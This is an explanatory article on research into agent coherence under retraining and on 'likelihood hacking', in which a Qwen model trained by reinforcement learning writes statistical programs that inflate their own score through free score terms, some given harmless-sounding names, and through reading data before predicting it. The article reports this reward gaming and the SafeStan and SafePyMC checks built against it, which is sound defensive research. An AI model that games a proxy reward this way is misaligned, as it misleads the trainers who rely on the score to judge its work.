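probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action ÷ δ)

where the value is the logarithm of the chance of success, and a smaller δ makes the agent favour the best action more strongly.

The paper gives the example of a mountain race in which runners choose between a ridge and a forest path. Both routes fork. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other into a chasm, while either forest branch succeeds 3/4 of the time. In a model of random runners, the ridge has a success rate of 1/2. When conditioned on success, the model chooses the ridge only 40% of the time, even though it would then always avoid the chasm. A coherent agent with δ = 1 treats the ridge as certain success and weighs it against the forest as 1 to 3/4, so it takes the ridge 57% of the time, while an optimal agent would always take it.

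The coherent agent predicts its own moves correctly but still chooses the worse route 43% of the time. Under the 2024 definition it would count as incoherent, because asking it for success would raise its chance of choosing the better route from 57% to 64%.

### Three views of retraining

Karwowski and Douglas then show that retraining is equivalent to two other procedures. One changes the reward and keeps the original model. After each round, it subtracts a penalty for each action from the original reward, with larger penalties for actions the latest policy is less likely to take. This spreads a reward that came only at the end of the game to the earlier moves.

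The other procedure lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a policy favours actions with higher rewards. In the card game, this amounts to keeping only the random players whose cards would win several times in a row. Requiring four wins keeps every player with three diamonds, who make up 1/8 of the total. It keeps only 1/16 of those who opened with a heart, or 1/32 of the total. The odds of a diamond are then 4:1, a probability of 4/5, which is the same as after three rounds of retraining.

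The match with temperature holds only if chance plays no part in how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Otherwise, selecting for repeated success also selects for lucky responses, which the agent can't count on. In one counterexample, the two methods give an action probabilities of 25/61 and 7/17. This gap of about 0.2 percentage points is enough to rule out a general equivalence. Retraining and changing the reward give the same policies with or without chance.

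Developers can imitate a lower temperature by having a model produce many answers and keeping the best, but this takes extra computing time whenever someone uses the model. Because of the equivalence, they could instead do the extra computing in advance, by retraining the model. Karwowski and Douglas prove that each round of retraining never lowers the expected reward, as the developers specified it. If that reward is only a proxy, a more coherent agent will pursue it more effectively and may sooner reach the point where the true reward starts to fall.

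The experiments use 140 random MDPs with between 4 and 122 states. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning with neural networks tends to succeed in environments where the best action is the same whether the agent will later move at random or play perfectly. Incoherence comes from confusing those two cases, so Karwowski and Douglas expected more of it in environments where the best actions differ. Incoherence was higher in those environments, with a correlation of 0.395. Its correlation with a second measure of difficulty, an estimate of Laidlaw's "effective horizon", was 0.244. Both results support the idea but leave most of the variation in incoherence unexplained.

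In the same MDPs, the authors retrained a random policy four times and found that reward rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.978. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two quantities that move steadily over a few rounds will be strongly correlated. Pooling all the MDPs gave a correlation of 0.863, which is better evidence, but these were exact calculations in tiny environments, without a neural network. The authors suggest that developers could track incoherence to monitor training. They propose chess as a next test, because researchers could control the training games and compare a model's choices with the coherent ones.

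## Likelihood hacking: reward gaming in statistical programs

Unlike the Goodhart paper, which tested proxies drawn at random, *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* examines a proxy that statisticians use in practice, with tools from Karwowski's doctoral field, the study of the mathematical meaning of programs. Karwowski wrote it with Younesse Kaddar, Zihuiwen Ye, Esmeralda S. Whitammer and Sam Staton, and presented it in August 2026 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI.

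Likelihood hacking matters to SynthStats because the project aims to have machines write statistical models that people can rely on. ARIA suggests that scientific world models, combined with mathematical proofs, may be a way to get the benefits of powerful AI without the harm. A world model is a formal description of how some part of the world behaves, which people could use to predict the effects of an AI system's actions. Staton's biography for a talk at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, on the university's *Guest Details* page, gives the aim of SynthStats as "synthesizing world models for safe AI". Staton also holds an ARIA grant for the underlying theory. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* describes that project, which uses category theory to analyse how statistical models fit together.

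### A score that the program reports about itself

For three tosses of a coin, an honest probabilistic program might first draw the coin's bias p, its chance of landing heads, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then scores each toss by the probability that a coin with that bias would land that way. Averaging over all values of p gives the marginal likelihood, the probability that the whole program assigns to the data:

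Z(data) = average over p of [p^(number of heads) × (1 − p)^(number of tails)]

With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the sequences 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4 and the other six each have probability 1/12, for a total of 1. The training reward is the logarithm of Z, so this program's reward is log(1/4), or about −1.39, when the data are 000.

Many of these languages also let the programmer add any number to the log score, for instance to express expert knowledge. Adding 3 multiplies every Z by about 20, so the eight values now sum to about 20 and the reward for 000 rises from −1.39 to +1.61. The fit is no better, since Z for 000 is still three times Z for 001. The paper defines a likelihood hack as a program whose values of Z over all possible data do not sum to 1.

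The score compares models fairly only if their totals are 1. If the coin is fair, each sequence has probability 1/8. A program that assumes a fair coin then scores −2.08 on average and the program with the unknown bias scores −2.21, so the better model scores higher. Karwowski and colleagues show in general that, among programs with a total of 1, the one whose probabilities match the true source of the data gets the highest average score. But with the bonus of 3, the worse program averages +0.79 and beats the better one. The proxy reward is therefore reliable for comparing programs with a total of 1 but useless once other programs are allowed, which makes it closer to Wentworth's dead snakes than to a proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere.

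### What the language model found

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs for three coin flips in PyMC, a Python statistics library. At each step, the model wrote 800 programs, 160 for each of five prompts, and training reinforced those that scored well compared with others for the same prompt. Every five steps, the researchers took 5 to 10 programs, estimated Z for all eight sequences and checked the total. By step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each of the two runs had failed.

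| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with a free score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a positive reward | 64 (0.4%) | 42 (0.2%) |
| Programs at the reward cap of +20 | 5 | 12 |

A positive reward strongly suggests a hack, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so a valid log score cannot exceed 0. The researchers examined 108 positive-reward programs from these runs, including two from unfinished steps, and found numerical evidence of hacking in 86. The other 22 were unresolved. A program with a negative reward can also contain a hack. In one case, the hack added about 1.39 to the score, but the total was still −0.51.

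The simplest exploit added a constant of about 9.21, which multiplies every Z by 10,000. Others added a term that grows as p approaches 0, reaching about 69 when p is 0.001. Several of these terms had harmless-sounding names such as "regularisation" or "bias_prior". The paper calls this camouflage, but it need not involve intent to deceive. Programmers use the same PyMC function for real regularisation, and the model may have copied their habits.

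According to the abstract, models discover exploits within the first few steps of training, which drives violations well above the level in untrained models. The speed is less surprising given that untrained models already produce some suspect programs. A rough classifier flagged 0.79% of the 1,400 programs that the researchers sampled from seven untrained models. At that rate, a batch of 800 would contain about six suspect programs before any training. One exploit in the paper's catalogue, with a reward of +7.62, dates from step 0.

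The evidence that training made hacking more common is also fairly weak. Free score terms appeared several times as often after training as suspect programs did in the output of seven untrained models, but the researchers trained a different model. A wider audit of six training runs without safeguards found a wrong total in only 11 of 961 sampled programs, or 1.1%.

Hacks also appeared in a second experiment. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps to write programs that fit straight lines to data, this time in Stan, a dedicated statistical language. One program scored 1,842, compared with an average of −2.86, because it added the squares of its prediction errors to its score, so worse predictions scored higher. However, the share of hacks did not clearly rise during training. The model settled on a small set of correct programs with ordinary scores, and by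 the end only about 5% of its outputs were distinct. It also had some help finding exploits, because one prompt included a program that scored the same data twice and described that program as "a compact high-score pattern".

In *Investigating reward hacking*, an EleutherAI team with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit also found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models, the family used in the coin experiment, tend not to carry reward hacking over from one coding problem to another. So the coin experiment shows that exploits are easy to find by chance and highly rewarded, but a longer run would be needed to tell whether they become dominant.

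### Rules that keep the total at 1

Karwowski and colleagues propose to remove the exploits from the language itself. In their restricted language, a program has to follow three rules:

- It uses each data point exactly once, to score it, and can't read the value before then.
- It can't add free terms to the score.
- It can't add two probability densities together, though it can mix them with weights that sum to 1.

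The table applies some cheats to the three tosses. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

| Program | Reward for 000 | Total over all eight sequences | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, unknown bias | −1.39 | 1 | Nothing |
| Adds 3 to its log score | +1.61 | 20.1 | Free score term |
| Reads each toss, then "predicts" it | 0 | 8 | Reading data before scoring it |
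| Adds two fair-coin distributions for each toss | 0 | 8 | Adding densities |

The last two programs never earn a positive reward, so a trainer who looked only for rewards above zero would miss them. The Qwen model wrote a program that reads the data first and calculates the coin's bias from the tosses it was supposed to predict.

Scoring data twice also makes the total wrong, but doesn't always benefit the program. With a fair coin, each toss would contribute 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, and the total would drop to 1/8. For continuous measurements such as height, probability densities can exceed 1, so counting them twice can raise the total.

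The rules work because they make Z sum to 1 over all eight sequences. For a fixed bias p, this can be checked by starting the sum with the last toss. Whatever the first two tosses were, the third contributes p for heads and 1 − p for tails, which sum to 1, so it drops out. The second and then the first toss drop out in the same way, leaving a total of 1. Since this is true for every p, it is also true of the average. A program may use earlier tosses to predict later ones, because the later toss's probabilities still sum to 1 whatever came before. A free score term would leave a factor that does not drop out.

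The full proof extends this argument to every program in the restricted language. It shows that the smallest programs have a total of 1 and that each permitted way of combining programs keeps the total at 1. This requires an exact mathematical meaning for every program, including those whose totals are wrong, which comes from work Staton published in 2017.

A compiler can enforce the rules by reading the code, without running the program or estimating a total. Early stopping, the remedy in the Goodhart paper, requires a limit on how far the proxy might be from the true reward. The rules don't require one, but they address only one way of gaming one kind of reward.

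Language models that write statistical programs also make ordinary errors. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) constrains small models because they often produce programs with broken syntax or flawed inference. Likelihood hacks are harder to notice because they can run without error and receive an excellent score.

### Testing the checks

The researchers built two checkers for existing languages. SafePyMC inspects a finished PyMC model and rejects it if it contains free score terms or unrestricted custom densities, or if it isn't properly connected to the data. It rejected all 20 exploits that the researchers had picked from the highest-scoring programs, and it accepted one honest program. But nearly all the top-scoring exploits relied on the same PyMC function, so forbidding that function was enough. Because Python lets a program alter its own objects while running, SafePyMC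 can never catch everything.

SafeStan applies stricter rules to Stan, whose code is easier to analyse in advance. In one training run, the researchers translated the model's PyMC programs into Stan and penalised those that failed a lightweight version of the SafeStan check. They penalised eight of 4,800 programs over 12 steps, including five that only mentioned the forbidden function in a comment. In a separate 12-step run, GPT-5.2 judged the programs instead. It labelled five of 9,203 as likelihood hacks, and the researchers penalised the three it was most confident about.

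According to the published abstract, SafeStan "suppresses" likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. In the coin experiments, the audit found no wrong totals among 218 sampled programs from training with the SafeStan check, compared with 11 in 961 without safeguards. If the check had made no difference, a sample of that size would still have contained no wrong totals about one time in ten. Adding the 420 clean programs from training with the GPT-5.2 judge makes luck a much less likely explanation, but the combined result is evidence for using some safeguard, not for SafeStan in particular. The 12-step runs were also shorter than the original runs of 28 or 29 steps, so exploits had less time to spread. The body of the paper contains a more modest claim than the abstract, that the 12-step runs "establish integration and rejection behaviour".

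### What the rules cost and what they miss

The forbidden constructs have legitimate uses, so the researchers collected 1,163 existing Stan models and asked a language model to translate each into SafeStan. It left 315 unchanged and adapted 406 with minor, mechanical edits, so 62% were compatible, with rates ranging from 49% to 88% across collections. They then ran the originals and the translations to confirm that the results matched.

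The most common obstacle was an improper prior, found in 164 models. Such a prior spreads equal weight over an infinite range, so its total is not finite. These models can still give sensible estimates, but they have no valid marginal likelihood and so could not be used with this reward. Replacing the improper priors with very wide proper ones and adding a built-in way to mix distributions would raise the share of compatible models to a projected 79.5%. Many of the remaining models need specialised scoring formulas, for example to track animal populations from repeated captures. The authors accept that the rules would be needlessly strict for a trusted human statistician, and justify them only where an optimiser is searching for loopholes.

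The theorem concerns the exact value of Z, but trainers usually have to estimate it on a computer with limited precision. A program could still earn a false reward, for example by causing a numerical overflow. More complicated models would need rougher approximations, and the authors expect these to open new ways to attack the method that estimates the score.

A total of 1 doesn't guarantee a good model either. A program that predicts 000 with certainty obeys every rule and earns the highest possible honest reward if the data happen to be 000. Trainers can detect the problem only by testing the program on other tosses.
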